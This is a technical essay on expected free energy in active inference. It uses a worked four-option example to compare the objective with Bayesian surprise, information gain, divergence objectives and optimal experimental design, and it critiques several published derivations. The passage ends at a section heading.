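# Expected free energy and its links to Bayesian surprise, artificial curiosity and risk-sensitive control

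## The quantities involved and an example with four options

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that grew out of neuroscience, developed largely by Karl Friston and his collaborators at University College London. In this theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings. It perceives by fitting its beliefs to what it has sensed, and it acts by choosing the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*, a score that is lower for plans expected to bring preferred outcomes and information. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) set out the mathematics for problems with finitely many states in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*. They also claim that removing different sources of uncertainty from the problem turns expected free energy into objectives already used in statistics, engineering or economics.

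We compare four of those older traditions. Optimal experimental design is the search for the experiment that will teach the experimenter most, and it goes back to Lindley's 1956 paper in *The Annals of Mathematical Statistics*. Work on curiosity in artificial agents starts with Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), which rewarded a controller for improving its own model of the world. Risk-sensitive control, which takes into account the variability of reward as well as its average, starts with Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). KL control penalizes a controller for pushing a system away from what it would do without control. It starts in the mid-2000s with two papers, Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* and Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*.

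Active inference also has a more general foundation, the free energy principle, which is a mathematical account of how a thing must behave, given that it exists. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) liken it to the principle of least action in physics and acknowledge that, as mathematics, it is not falsifiable. Expected free energy is a formula, so anyone can compute it and compare it with other objectives without taking a position on the principle.

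### Four options

In this example, an agent must pick one of four options, once. The world is in condition A or condition B. The agent cannot see which, and gives each a probability of 0.5. Whatever it picks, it then either wins or loses.

The condition is the **hidden state** (s), which the agent does not observe directly but holds beliefs about. The win or loss is the **outcome** (o), which the agent will observe after acting. In an example from Da Costa and colleagues, warmth on the skin is an outcome and the temperature of the heat source is a hidden state. A "belief" in this literature is a probability distribution and does not imply conscious thought.

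TEST is in effect a bet on A. It wins with probability 0.9 if the state is A and 0.1 if the state is B. The other options have the same chance of winning in both states, which is 0.5 for COIN, 0.75 for STEADY and 1 for SURE. The last two columns of the table are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Option | Chance of a win in A | Chance of a win in B | Predicted chance of a win | Entropy of predicted outcomes | Ambiguity |
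|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEST | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| COIN | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| STEADY | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| SURE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The **predicted outcome distribution** holds the probabilities the agent gives to outcomes if it takes a given option. To get it, average the chances over the states:

p(o) = Σₛ p(o|s) p(s)

The predicted probability of a win on TEST is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. So TEST and COIN have the same predicted outcomes, and an agent that cared only about how often it wins would have no reason to prefer either.

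What separates them is **Bayes' rule**, which turns the belief before an outcome (the prior) into the belief after it (the posterior):

p(s|o) = p(o|s) p(s) / p(o)

A win on TEST raises the probability of A to 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9, so the belief moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1). A loss moves it to (0.1, 0.9). With COIN, STEADY or SURE, each outcome has the same probability in both states, so p(o|s) / p(o) is 1 and the belief does not change.

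With two states, p(o) is easy to calculate by hand. In a realistic model it is a sum over far too many possibilities, so active inference uses an approximation. The agent adjusts a simpler distribution to minimise variational free energy, which Da Costa and colleagues show can never be lower than −ln p(o). In the four-option example the exact answer is available, so the approximation cannot cause any difference between two objectives.

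The quantity −ln p(o) is the **surprisal** of the outcome, also called Shannon surprise. It is zero for an outcome that was certain and grows without limit as the outcome becomes less probable. Either outcome of TEST or COIN has a surprisal of 0.693. A win under STEADY has a surprisal of 0.288, and a loss has 1.386. Some fields use base-2 logarithms and measure surprisal in bits, as *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* does. One bit is 0.693 nats, the surprisal of either outcome of a fifty-fifty gamble.

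**Entropy** is average surprisal:

H(o) = −Σₒ p(o) ln p(o)

Entropy measures how unsure the agent is about what it will observe. For STEADY, the entropy is 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.562. A fair coin has the highest entropy possible with two outcomes, and SURE has zero entropy.

**Ambiguity** is what remains of that entropy for an agent that already knows the hidden state:

Σₛ p(s) H(o|s)

where H(o|s) is the entropy of outcomes within state s. In either state TEST splits its outcomes nine to one, and the entropy of a nine-to-one split is 0.325. For the other three options knowing the state is no help at all, so ambiguity equals the full entropy. The name can mislead here. COIN has the highest ambiguity of the four, yet there is nothing about it for the agent to clear up. It is simply noisy.

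One more piece of equipment does most of the work in what follows. The **KL divergence** (for Kullback and Leibler) compares two distributions p and q:

D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p‖q) between two probability distributions p and q is the average of log(p/q), taken under p. It is zero only when p and q are equal. Swapping p and q usually changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

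### Bayesian surprise and surprisal

An improbable event need not be an instructive one. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, a conference paper of 2005, proposed to measure surprise by how far an observation moves the observer's beliefs. Their **Bayesian surprise** is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior:

D[p(s|o) ‖ p(s)]

For either outcome of TEST, the Bayesian surprise is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats. For every outcome of the other three options, it is zero. Itti and Baldi use base-2 logarithms and call the unit a "wow", so the surprise of a TEST result is about 0.53 wow.

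Surprisal and Bayesian surprise therefore differ sharply in the example. TEST and COIN outcomes all have the same surprisal, but only the TEST outcomes carry any Bayesian surprise. A loss on STEADY is the least probable outcome and so has the highest surprisal, but the agent learns nothing from it. Itti and Baldi similarly point out that an outlier that is very improbable under both of two rival hypotheses stands out but doesn't help in choosing between them. Their best-known illustration is a television showing static. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes a viewer who switches on the set and is at first highly surprised to find random pixels. Every later frame is just as improbable, but after a moment the viewer has nothing left to learn from the static. Itti and Baldi (2009) state the general rule that only data that substantially change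 beliefs yield surprise, however rare the data may be.

There is a simple identity behind this. Rearrange Bayes' rule, take logs, and average over the posterior, and surprisal splits in two:

−ln p(o) = D[p(s|o) ‖ p(s)] − Σₛ p(s|o) ln p(o|s)

The first part is Bayesian surprise. The 2025 paper *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* calls the second part perceived uncertainty, which is how improbable the outcome still looks after the agent has updated its beliefs. The split is 0.693 = 0.368 + 0.325 for a TEST result and 1.386 = 0 + 1.386 for a loss on STEADY. With discrete outcomes the second part is never negative, so Bayesian surprise cannot exceed surprisal. An outcome must therefore be at least somewhat improbable for an agent to learn much from it.

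Surprisal is not a reliable stand-in for Bayesian surprise. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, count two measures as indistinguishable if one is always a strictly increasing function of the other, because then no experiment that correlates them with brain activity or behaviour can favour either. Surprisal and Bayesian surprise fail this criterion because surprisal depends only on the predicted probability of the outcome, whereas Bayesian surprise depends on the whole belief about the hidden state. TEST and COIN form about the smallest counterexample one could build. In practice the two measures often move together, as *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) points out, so a loose correlation between them in a dataset is no evidence that they are the same.

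Itti and Baldi also tested their measure on people, tracking the eyes of eight volunteers as they watched video clips and computing Bayesian surprise for small patches of the picture. They found that 72% of gaze shifts landed on places more surprising than average, rising to 84% for targets that all four viewers of a clip chose at once. By their scoring, surprise predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next best measure, which looked for outliers. This is decent evidence that the distinction matters outside mathematics, but they computed surprise from the beliefs of a bank of simple feature detectors and did not measure what the viewers expected to see.

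Papers differ in which distribution they put first in the KL divergence that defines Bayesian surprise. Itti and Baldi put the posterior first. Modirshanechi and colleagues put the prior first, and cite other papers by Baldi and by Schmidhuber for that form. For a TEST result, the posterior-first form gives 0.368 and the prior-first form gives 0.511. If TEST revealed the state with certainty, the posterior-first form would give 0.693 and the prior-first form would be infinite. Only the posterior-first form averages to the mutual information, which is the property that matters for planning.

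### Before the outcome and after it

Bayesian surprise is a number the agent has only once it has seen the outcome. A planner has to choose before that, so the most it can use is an average over the outcomes it predicts. That average is the **expected information gain**, and it is equal to the **mutual information** of hidden state and outcome:

I(s; o) = Σₒ p(o) D[p(s|o) ‖ p(s)] = H(o) − Σₛ p(s) H(o|s)

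The right-hand side is entropy minus ambiguity, the last two columns of the table. It is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 for TEST and zero for the other options. An option is informative to the extent that its outcomes are hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew the state. COIN's outcomes are hard to predict now, and knowing the state would not make them any easier to predict.

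On a first try at TEST, the expected Bayesian surprise equals the actual surprise after the result, but only because a win and a loss shift the belief by equal amounts in opposite directions. Suppose the agent wins, now believes (0.9, 0.1), and takes TEST again with the state unchanged. It predicts a win with probability 0.82. A second win would move its belief only slightly, for a Bayesian surprise of 0.066. A loss would return the belief to (0.5, 0.5), for a Bayesian surprise of 0.511 (the reversed figure from before, since these are the same two beliefs in the opposite order). The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.146, and a planner has to use this average because it doesn't yet know the result.

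That loss also leaves the agent less certain than before. The entropy of its belief rises from 0.325 to 0.693, even though the loss is the outcome with the highest Bayesian surprise. For a single outcome, then, Bayesian surprise measures how much the belief changed, whether or not the agent became more certain. Averaged over outcomes, Bayesian surprise and the fall in entropy are equal, at 0.146.

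The small number for the second win is an example of what *Mutual Information Surprise* calls "posterior stubbornness", where each new observation changes the belief less as evidence accumulates. The paper treats this as a limitation, but whether it is one depends on the task. When an agent is deciding whether to run another test, it seems right that a nearly settled question should be worth little, provided the world has not changed in the meantime.

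Expected information gain has many names. Da Costa and colleagues list epistemic value, intrinsic value and intrinsic motivation, along with salience when the unknown is a hidden state and novelty when it is a parameter of the model. They add that, "rather confusingly", visual search researchers call it Bayesian surprise. They also equate it with the value of information in economics, which needs more care because that term usually means an amount of extra reward. That amount is zero for a test from which the agent would learn a great deal but which would change none of its decisions.

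### Preferences as probabilities

So far the agent has beliefs but no goals. Active inference represents goals in an unusual way, as a **preference distribution**. This is a probability distribution over outcomes (or states), written C(o), that makes the preferred ones more probable. In the example, C assigns probability 0.75 to a win and 0.25 to a loss.

Da Costa and colleagues describe this as an optimism built into the agent's model, and give a body temperature of around 37°C as an example of a preference people are born with. The practical advantage is that preference and information are measured in the same units, so they can be added. A win, for example, is better than a loss by ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.099 nats. Sharing a unit does not show that the exchange rate between them is right, because that rate depends on the value of 0.75 that someone chose for a win.

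Losing is given a nonzero probability under C, even though the agent does not want to lose, because the penalty for an outcome is −ln C(o). If C(o) were zero for a loss, the penalty would be infinite, and the agent would refuse every option with even a remote chance of losing, however good the option was otherwise.

The distribution C can be read as a target to match or only as a way of scoring outcomes, and the example includes STEADY and SURE to distinguish these readings. STEADY matches the target exactly because it wins three times in four, while SURE wins too often. If C only scores outcomes, SURE is better because it always delivers the outcome with the higher score.

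Writers on active inference often say that agents act to minimise surprise. This makes sense only if surprise means surprisal under a model that includes the agent's preferences, where a loss has a surprisal of 1.386 nats however confidently the agent predicted it. If it meant surprisal under the agent's own predictions, an option that was certain to lose would be ideal, because its surprisal would also be zero.

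## Computing expected free energy, and where its information term comes from

Expected free energy compares two models of what will happen if the agent takes a given option. One holds the agent's plain predictions, p(o, s) = p(o|s) p(s). The other, p̃(o, s), describes a future in which the agent gets what it prefers, and is known as the *biased* model. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, credit the definition to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues:

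G = E[ln p(s) − ln p̃(o, s)]

The average, written E, runs over the agent's plain predictions, so each option has its own G.

The formula means little until one fixes the biased model. The usual choice attaches the preferences to outcomes and leaves the agent's reading of those outcomes alone:

p̃(o, s) = C(o) p(s|o)

In the biased model for TEST, a win has probability 0.75 instead of 0.5, but it is just as strong evidence for A as before.

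### Two ways to split it

Put that biased model into the definition and collect terms:

G = E[ln p(s) − ln C(o) − ln p(s|o)]

G = E[−ln C(o)] − E[ln (p(s|o) / p(s))]

G = expected cost − expected information gain

**Expected cost** is the average penalty −ln C(o) over the outcomes the agent predicts. Its negative is called pragmatic value or extrinsic value.

For the other split, use Bayes' rule in the form p(s|o) / p(s) = p(o|s) / p(o) and substitute it into the second line:

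G = E[−ln C(o)] − E[ln p(o|s)] + E[ln p(o)]

G = E[ln (p(o) / C(o))] + E[−ln p(o|s)]

G = risk term + ambiguity

The **risk term** is D[p(o) ‖ C(o)], the KL divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. Many papers just call it "risk", although it has little to do with the variability of reward that economists mean by the word.

With a preference of 0.75 for a win, the negative log preference is 0.288 nats for a win and 1.386 nats for a loss. TEST wins half the time, so its expected negative log preference is 0.5 × 0.288 + 0.5 × 1.386 = 0.837 nats. The rest of the table follows the same way.

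| Option | Expected cost | Expected information gain | Risk term | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEST | 0.837 | 0.368 | 0.144 | 0.325 | 0.469 |
| COIN | 0.837 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.693 | 0.837 |
| STEADY | 0.562 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| SURE | 0.288 | 0 | 0.288 | 0 | 0.288 |

SURE ranks first, followed by TEST, STEADY and COIN. An agent that considered only expected cost would rank STEADY above TEST, since STEADY wins three times in four. The information gain of 0.368 reverses that order. It is slightly odd that expected free energy rewards learning here, because the agent in the example chooses only once and will never use what it learns.

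The table also shows that expected free energy uses the preference distribution C to score outcomes, while the risk term alone treats C as a target. STEADY matches C perfectly and has a risk term of zero, yet SURE still has the lower expected free energy. When an option provides no information, its risk term and ambiguity always add up to its expected cost, so matching C does not in itself lower the total.

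Both splits assume that the agent infers perfectly. The assumption enters with the factor p(s|o) in the biased model, which is the exact posterior, whereas a realistic agent has only an approximation q(s|o). Without the assumption, as Millidge and colleagues show, the first split gains a third term:

G = expected cost + inference error − expected information gain

The inference error is the average of D[q(s|o) ‖ p(s|o)], and the agent now measures its information gain with q. An overcautious agent might move only to 0.8 after a TEST result when it should move to 0.9. Its information gain is then 0.193 and its inference error is 0.044. Its G for TEST is about 0.69 instead of 0.469, so poor inference makes the informative option look worse.

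### Learning how the options work

So far the agent has known that TEST wins nine times in ten in condition A. An agent that has to learn such probabilities treats them as additional unknowns, the parameters θ of its model. The formula for expected free energy then has another subtracted term, the information gain about θ, known in this literature as **novelty**.

Suppose the agent does not know how COIN is weighted. It thinks the coin wins either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability, whatever the condition. The predicted chance of a win is still 0.5, and a toss still gives no information about A and B, but it now shifts the belief about the weighting exactly as a TEST result shifts the belief about the condition. Novelty is 0.368, which lowers the expected free energy of COIN from 0.837 to 0.469, the same as TEST's.

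The formula in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) would give a different number. It adds ambiguity and subtracts novelty, but it computes ambiguity for an agent that already knows θ. For the coin of unknown weighting, this ambiguity is 0.325 nats, compared with 0.693 for an agent ignorant of θ. The difference of 0.368 nats is what the agent stands to learn, so subtracting novelty as well counts the same information twice. With the risk term from the table, the formula would put COIN at 0.101, well ahead of TEST. Comparing values across papers therefore requires checking which ambiguity each paper uses.

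### Four formulations and the search for a root

Papers on active inference use four formulations of expected free energy and often treat them as rearrangements of one another. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) tried to derive all four from a single root definition. They strictly separate the agent's predictions, which they call the forecast, F, from its goals, which they call the target, T. They object that earlier work uses P(o) for both the preferences and the outcomes the model predicts, then applies Bayes' rule to a mixture of the two, although the rule holds only among the factors of one distribution.

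| Formulation | Formula | Value for TEST |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over outcomes plus ambiguity | D[F(o) ‖ T(o)] + E[H(o given s)] | 0.469 |
| Information gain and pragmatic value | −(information gain) − E[ln T(o)] | 0.469 |
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | D[F(s) ‖ T(s)] + E[H(o given s)] | 0.573 |
| Entropy plus expected energy | −H[F(s)] − E[ln T(o, s)] | 0.573 |

The last two rows need preferences over states. For TEST, a preference of 0.75 for a win corresponds to a preference of 0.8125 for condition A, because 0.9 × 0.8125 + 0.1 × 0.1875 = 0.75.

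Champion and colleagues start from risk over outcomes plus ambiguity, and derive the formulation with information gain and pragmatic value by the algebra above. To get the formulation with risk over states, they add the average of D[F(s|o) ‖ T(s|o)]. This term is never negative, so the result is only an upper bound on the starting expression. For TEST, the term is 0.104, which raises the value from 0.469 to 0.573. Entropy plus expected energy equals this bound.

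By these numbers, the version with preferences over states is not mathematically equivalent to the one with preferences over outcomes, although Millidge and colleagues described it that way in 2020. The two versions build different biased models. Preferences over outcomes are combined with the agent's posterior, p(s|o), while preferences over states are combined with its likelihood, p(o|s). A biased model can keep both the posterior and the likelihood only if it is identical to the forecast, in which case the agent already expects what it prefers.

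The option with the lowest upper bound need not have the lowest expected free energy, because the gap between the two can differ from option to option. Champion and colleagues' further claim that minimising the upper bound will also minimise the root is therefore too strong.

They point out that the derivation requires the target to share the forecast's likelihood, and that many preferences over outcomes are incompatible with this. In their example, an outcome has probability 0.6 in one state and 0.4 in the other, and the agent's preferences give it probability 0.8. Solving for the matching preferences over states gives 2 and −1, which are not probabilities. TEST has the same problem if the agent's preferences give a win probability 0.95. Even an agent certain of being in A would win only 90% of the time, so no preference over A and B can produce 0.95.

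This restriction matters only to a modeller who wants all four formulations at once. One who uses risk over outcomes plus ambiguity, without converting it into the versions with states, can choose any preferences.

The other failure, which is harder to avoid, is that according to Champion and colleagues nobody has justified the root that recovers all four formulations, except by pointing out that it looks sensible. A 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston does justify risk over states plus ambiguity, starting from the assumption that the agent will reach the states it prefers. But with that as the root, the two formulations with outcome preferences become lower bounds on it, and minimising a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the quantity it bounds is small. Champion and colleagues leave open whether some other factorisation of the target would do better.

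### Projecting free energy into the future

Advocates of active inference argue that because agents minimise variational free energy, an agent must, to be consistent, believe that it will choose plans that keep its free energy low in future. It does not know the future outcomes, so it averages over them and minimises an *expected* free energy. This quantity contains an information gain, so on this argument curiosity follows from the same principle as perception, whereas reinforcement-learning researchers usually add an exploration bonus by hand.

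The argument works only if expected free energy really is variational free energy carried forward in time. Millidge and colleagues checked. For an outcome the agent has already seen, variational free energy is the average of ln q(s|o) − ln p(o, s) over the approximate posterior q(s|o). It has two properties that they think any extension should keep: reducing it brings the approximate posterior closer to the true one, and it is never less than surprisal. They kept the formula, replaced the model with the biased model and averaged over predicted outcomes. The result is the **free energy of the future**. With exact inference it reads:

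free energy of the future = E[ln p(s|o) − ln p̃(o, s)]

expected free energy = E[ln p(s) − ln p̃(o, s)]

The two lines differ only in that the free energy of the future has the posterior where expected free energy has the prior. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves E[ln (p(s|o) / p(s))], the expected information gain. So expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus information gain, and in their words the epistemic term "is present by construction".

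In the four-option example the free energy of the future equals the expected cost, which is 0.837 for TEST and COIN, 0.562 for STEADY and 0.288 for SURE. It contains no reward for information. It can be written as an inaccuracy plus a complexity, where the complexity is the information gain with a plus sign. TEST has a complexity of 0.368 and an inaccuracy of 0.469, while COIN has a complexity of zero and an inaccuracy of 0.837. The totals are equal, so an agent that minimises the free energy of the future is indifferent to information here. Millidge and colleagues describe such an agent as exploring as little as possible because of the complexity term, which overstates the case, at least under exact inference and with the biased model used here.

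Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, and lowering it narrows the gap between them. The free energy of the future is likewise an upper bound on the expected cost. Expected free energy is normally below the expected cost by the amount of the information gain, so an agent that seeks information widens the gap. It would be an upper bound only if the inference error were larger than the information gain. Even for the overcautious agent in the earlier example, the error was 0.044, far below the gain of 0.193.

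Millidge and colleagues also examined several attempts to derive expected free energy as a proper bound. One averages the right expression, but over outcomes and states drawn independently of each other, when it should average over pairs that occur together. In the example, this error turns the reward for information into a penalty, raising the score of TEST to 1.348 while COIN stays at 0.837. Assuming that outcomes and states are independent would repair the derivation, but outcomes would then carry no information about states. Other attempts, including one in Parr's 2019 doctoral thesis, assume that the posterior equals the prior. This sets the information gain to zero, which removes the term they were meant to explain.

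None of this makes expected free energy a bad objective, and Millidge and colleagues do not claim that it does. They accept that exploring may worsen results now and improve them later, and that the information term will shrink as the agent learns. They point out that this is the standard argument for adding an exploration bonus by hand. They suspect that deriving curiosity properly would require a planner that links its time steps, so that it can account for how something learned now would improve a later choice.

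### Matching a distribution and seeking information

As a replacement they proposed the **free energy of the expected future**, a name unhelpfully close to the other two. It is the KL divergence of the whole set of predictions from the biased model:

D[p(o, s) ‖ p̃(o, s)] = E[D[p(o|s) ‖ C(o)]] − expected information gain

Unlike expected free energy, the new objective reduces to ordinary variational free energy once the agent has seen the outcome, so it can serve for both perception and planning. It contains the same information gain as expected free energy, and Millidge and colleagues infer that agents minimising either objective will explore in exactly the same way.

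The example contradicts them. For TEST, the two terms give 0.512 − 0.368 = 0.144, and for COIN they give 0.144 − 0 = 0.144. The objective therefore gives an informative option and a noisy one the same score, even though it contains an information gain. With exact inference, the posterior appears in both distributions and cancels, leaving only the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes. This is the risk term, which depends only on how often each option wins.

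This tie also bears on a broader theory. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, sort objectives into two classes. An **evidence objective** maximises E[ln C(o)], which amounts to minimising expected cost, and ordinary reward maximisation belongs here once one converts rewards into preferences. A **divergence objective** minimises D[p(o) ‖ C(o)], the risk term. KL control belongs to this class too, with states in place of outcomes. The classes differ by the entropy of the predicted outcomes:

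divergence = expected cost − H(o)

An agent with an evidence objective seeks the most preferred outcome, while an agent with a divergence objective tries to reproduce the whole preference distribution. When both objectives were given a target with two humps, the evidence objective produced one sharp spike at the peak, and the divergence objective reproduced both humps almost exactly. In the four-option example, the agent picks SURE under the evidence objective and STEADY under the divergence objective. The difference between the objectives fades as the preference distribution concentrates on a single outcome.

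Millidge and colleagues conclude that information-seeking comes from divergence objectives and that an agent needs one to have it. They reason that minimising a divergence favours high outcome entropy, which contains the information gain. But the rest of that entropy is ambiguity, so a divergence objective rewards noise as much as information. TEST and COIN tie under such an objective because they have the same entropy. Expected free energy favours TEST because it adds ambiguity as a penalty, which cancels the reward for noise and leaves only the reward for information. It is therefore neither an evidence objective nor a divergence objective.

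A divergence objective and expected free energy differ by the ambiguity, so they rank options the same way whenever every option has the same ambiguity, as when an agent's sensors are noiseless. When noise varies from option to option, the two objectives can rank them differently.

The 2021 paper mistakenly states that expected free energy is an upper bound on the divergence only when the information gain exceeds the outcome entropy. Its own equation implies that the bound holds only when the information gain does not exceed the entropy. With discrete outcomes the information gain can never exceed the entropy, so under exact inference expected free energy is always at least as large as the divergence, as it is for all four options here.

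Millidge and colleagues cite probability matching as behavioural evidence for divergence objectives. People who can choose between an option that pays off 90% of the time and one that pays off 10% of the time often choose the worse one in about a tenth of trials, though they would earn more by never choosing it. The paper presents this as exactly what a divergence objective predicts. But if the outcomes are wins and losses, the objective predicts matching for only one preference distribution. Someone who chooses the better option with probability x wins with probability 0.1 + 0.8x. Matching means x = 0.9, which gives a win rate of 0.82, so the preference distribution would have to assign probability 0.82 to winning. Someone whose distribution assigned 0.9 or more to winning would choose the better option every time.

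### Deriving it from physics

In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) defend expected free energy without appealing to variational free energy. They start with the joint probability of everything that happens to an agent and its surroundings over time, and ask how probable each course of action is. The key step comes from a 2022 paper by Friston and colleagues on path integrals, a method from physics that sums over every path a system could take. A 2022 handbook chapter on adaptive agents by Barp, Da Costa and colleagues belongs to the same line of work.

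Let s be the path of the external world, o the path of what the agent senses and a the path of its actions, all given what has happened so far. The authors interpret P(s, o|a) as the agent's predictions and P(s, o) as its preferences. Since ln P(a) does not depend on s or o, averaging over them leaves it unchanged:

−ln P(a) = E[ln P(s, o|a) − ln P(s, o, a)]

−ln P(a) = E[ln P(s|a) − ln P(s, o)] + E[ln P(o|s, a) − ln P(a|s, o)]

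The first average in the last line is the expected free energy. If the second average is zero, courses of action with lower expected free energy are more probable, and the formula is exact.

Da Costa and colleagues make it zero by assuming a **precise agent**, whose sensations and actions are completely determined by the path of the external world. Both conditional probabilities are then 1, so their logarithms are 0. They justify the assumption by arguing that people are large objects that obey classical mechanics, so a detailed enough description of the surroundings should determine what a person senses and does.

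But the assumption also removes the ambiguity, because if the external path fixes the outcome, the entropy of the outcome given that path is zero. We can apply this to the four options by enlarging the hidden state to include whatever decides each toss. COIN then has no noise, and its result reveals how the coin was bound to land, which is 0.693 nats of information about the enlarged state. TEST now also yields 0.693 nats. Expected cost minus information gain is 0.144 for both, so expected free energy has become a divergence objective and the two options tie again.

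An agent needs a coarser state, such as "condition A or B", to regard COIN as noise and TEST as informative. With a coarser state, the second average is zero only if its two halves cancel, and nothing in the derivation makes them cancel. Da Costa and colleagues warn against confusing external states with an agent's coarser representations of them, and set the representations aside. But the planning algorithm in the same paper uses the agent's own model of the world, which the derivation does not cover unless that model is also precise.

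They use the word "preferences" for P(s, o), the probability of what will happen, averaged over whatever the agent is likely to do. This probability includes the agent's habits, so an agent that reliably loses would count as preferring to lose. That may be acceptable in a description of behaviour, which is how they present the theory, but it gives no reason why an agent should look for information when a designer has chosen its preferences.

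The derivation also gives risk over states plus ambiguity. It gives the split into value and information only as a lower bound, the same inequality that Champion and colleagues found.

### Adding the term as a prior

The newest reply, from June 2026, returns to variational free energy. Nuijten and colleagues prove that an agent can minimise ordinary variational free energy and still end up with expected free energy as the cost of its plans, provided that its model includes some extra factors. They call these factors *epistemic priors*. There are three:

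- a prior over plans, proportional to the exponential of the entropy of the states that the plan leads to;
- a prior over states, proportional to the exponential of minus the ambiguity there;
- a prior over pairs of outcomes and states, proportional to the exponential of the information gained about θ.

With these priors, a preference distribution over states and a particular factorisation of the agent's beliefs, Proposition 1 of the paper states that

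variational free energy = average expected free energy of the plans + complexity + constant

Complexity here is a penalty on beliefs that depart from the model's own predictions. It also affects the choice of plan, so the resulting agent does not rank plans by expected free energy alone unless complexity is the same for all of them.

In a simplified version of the four-option example, the agent starts with no leaning towards any option but has preferences over outcomes. Its beliefs about outcomes are fixed at its predictions, so complexity is zero for each option. Minimising variational free energy then gives each option a probability proportional to exp(−expected cost): 0.198 each for TEST and COIN, 0.261 for STEADY and 0.343 for SURE. Adding a prior over options proportional to exp(expected information gain) makes TEST 1.44 times as probable as COIN before the agent considers its preferences.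 The final probabilities become proportional to exp(−expected free energy): 0.263 for TEST, 0.182 for COIN, 0.240 for STEADY and 0.315 for SURE.

It is hard to see how such a prior explains why the agent values information. Free energy contains minus the logarithm of every prior, so a prior proportional to exp(X) subtracts X from the objective, whatever X is. Reversing the sign in the exponent yields an agent that avoids information, and that agent also minimises variational free energy. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the priors to produce expected free energy, and that the priors do not encode intuitive beliefs held in advance. They interpret the priors only after constructing them, suggesting for instance that the prior over plans favours keeping options open.

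The priors are also unusual because each depends on the posterior that the agent is trying to compute, whereas a prior normally states what an agent believes before any inference. The agent therefore has to solve a fixed-point problem, finding beliefs that are optimal given priors that those same beliefs determine. This is more of a conceptual oddity than a practical obstacle, since Nuijten and colleagues report that ordinary gradient descent converged reliably in all their test environments.

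The proposition is more convincing as a computational result. Existing planners for expected free energy mostly rely on purpose-built searches through possible plans. Once the information term is part of the model, general methods of approximate inference can handle it along with the rest of the model. In the paper's maze experiments, the priors were enough to make agents check a cue before committing to a choice.

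## When minimising it amounts to optimal experimental design

Advocates of active inference count optimal experimental design as a special case of their theory. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) lists it alongside nine other special cases. *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) derives it in a few lines by removing the preferences over outcomes, which leaves only information gain. The derivation is sound, but it works for only one kind of preference, and an experimenter may want something other than what the agent ends up maximising.

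### Lindley's measure

Lindley was interested in experiments meant to produce knowledge, whether or not a decision hangs on it. In 1956 he proposed to score such an experiment by how far it should lower the entropy of the experimenter's belief:

expected information gain = H(s) − Σₒ p(o) H(s|o)

Here H(s) is the entropy of the belief before the outcome, and H(s|o) is its entropy after it. The expected reduction in entropy equals the entropy of the outcomes minus the ambiguity.

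Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) justifies using entropy rather than, say, the variance of an estimate by treating the experimenter as a forecaster. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) goes through the argument. The forecaster announces a probability for each possible state, and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true one. Under this *log score*, she expects to do best by announcing what she believes. If she believes 0.9 after a win, she expects 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325 by announcing 0.9, but only −0.362 by announcing 0.8. With TEST, her expected score rises from ln 0.5 = −0.693 before the result to −0.325 after it, and this improvement of 0.368 equals the expected information gain. Lindley's measure is therefore an expected utility for someone who cares only about the accuracy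 of her final forecast.

For measurements on a continuous scale there is a convenient closed form. Suppose the unknown is a number with a Gaussian prior of variance v, and an instrument reports it with Gaussian noise of variance r. The readings then have variance v + r. A Gaussian has entropy ½ ln(2πe × variance), so:

H(o) = ½ ln[2πe(v + r)]

ambiguity = ½ ln(2πe r)

expected information gain = ½ ln(1 + v/r)

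When v and r are equal, one reading provides 0.347 nats, slightly less than a TEST. Each further reading adds less, because n readings are equivalent to one with noise variance r/n. Three readings provide 0.693 nats in total, and it takes fifteen to reach 1.386.

MacKay's *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (1992) applied this idea to learning systems, such as neural networks, that can choose their next training example. If the noise is the same everywhere, the most informative example is the one where the system's prediction has the widest error bars. This example tends to be at the edges of the range of inputs, even if nobody needs predictions there.

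*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reviews later work. Outside simple cases like these, the main obstacle has been computation. The outcome probabilities are themselves averages over the unknown quantity, so the obvious method runs a second simulation inside the first. Halving the typical error then takes about eight times the computation, compared with four times for an ordinary simulation. Newer methods bring this back down to four.

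### Flat preferences over outcomes

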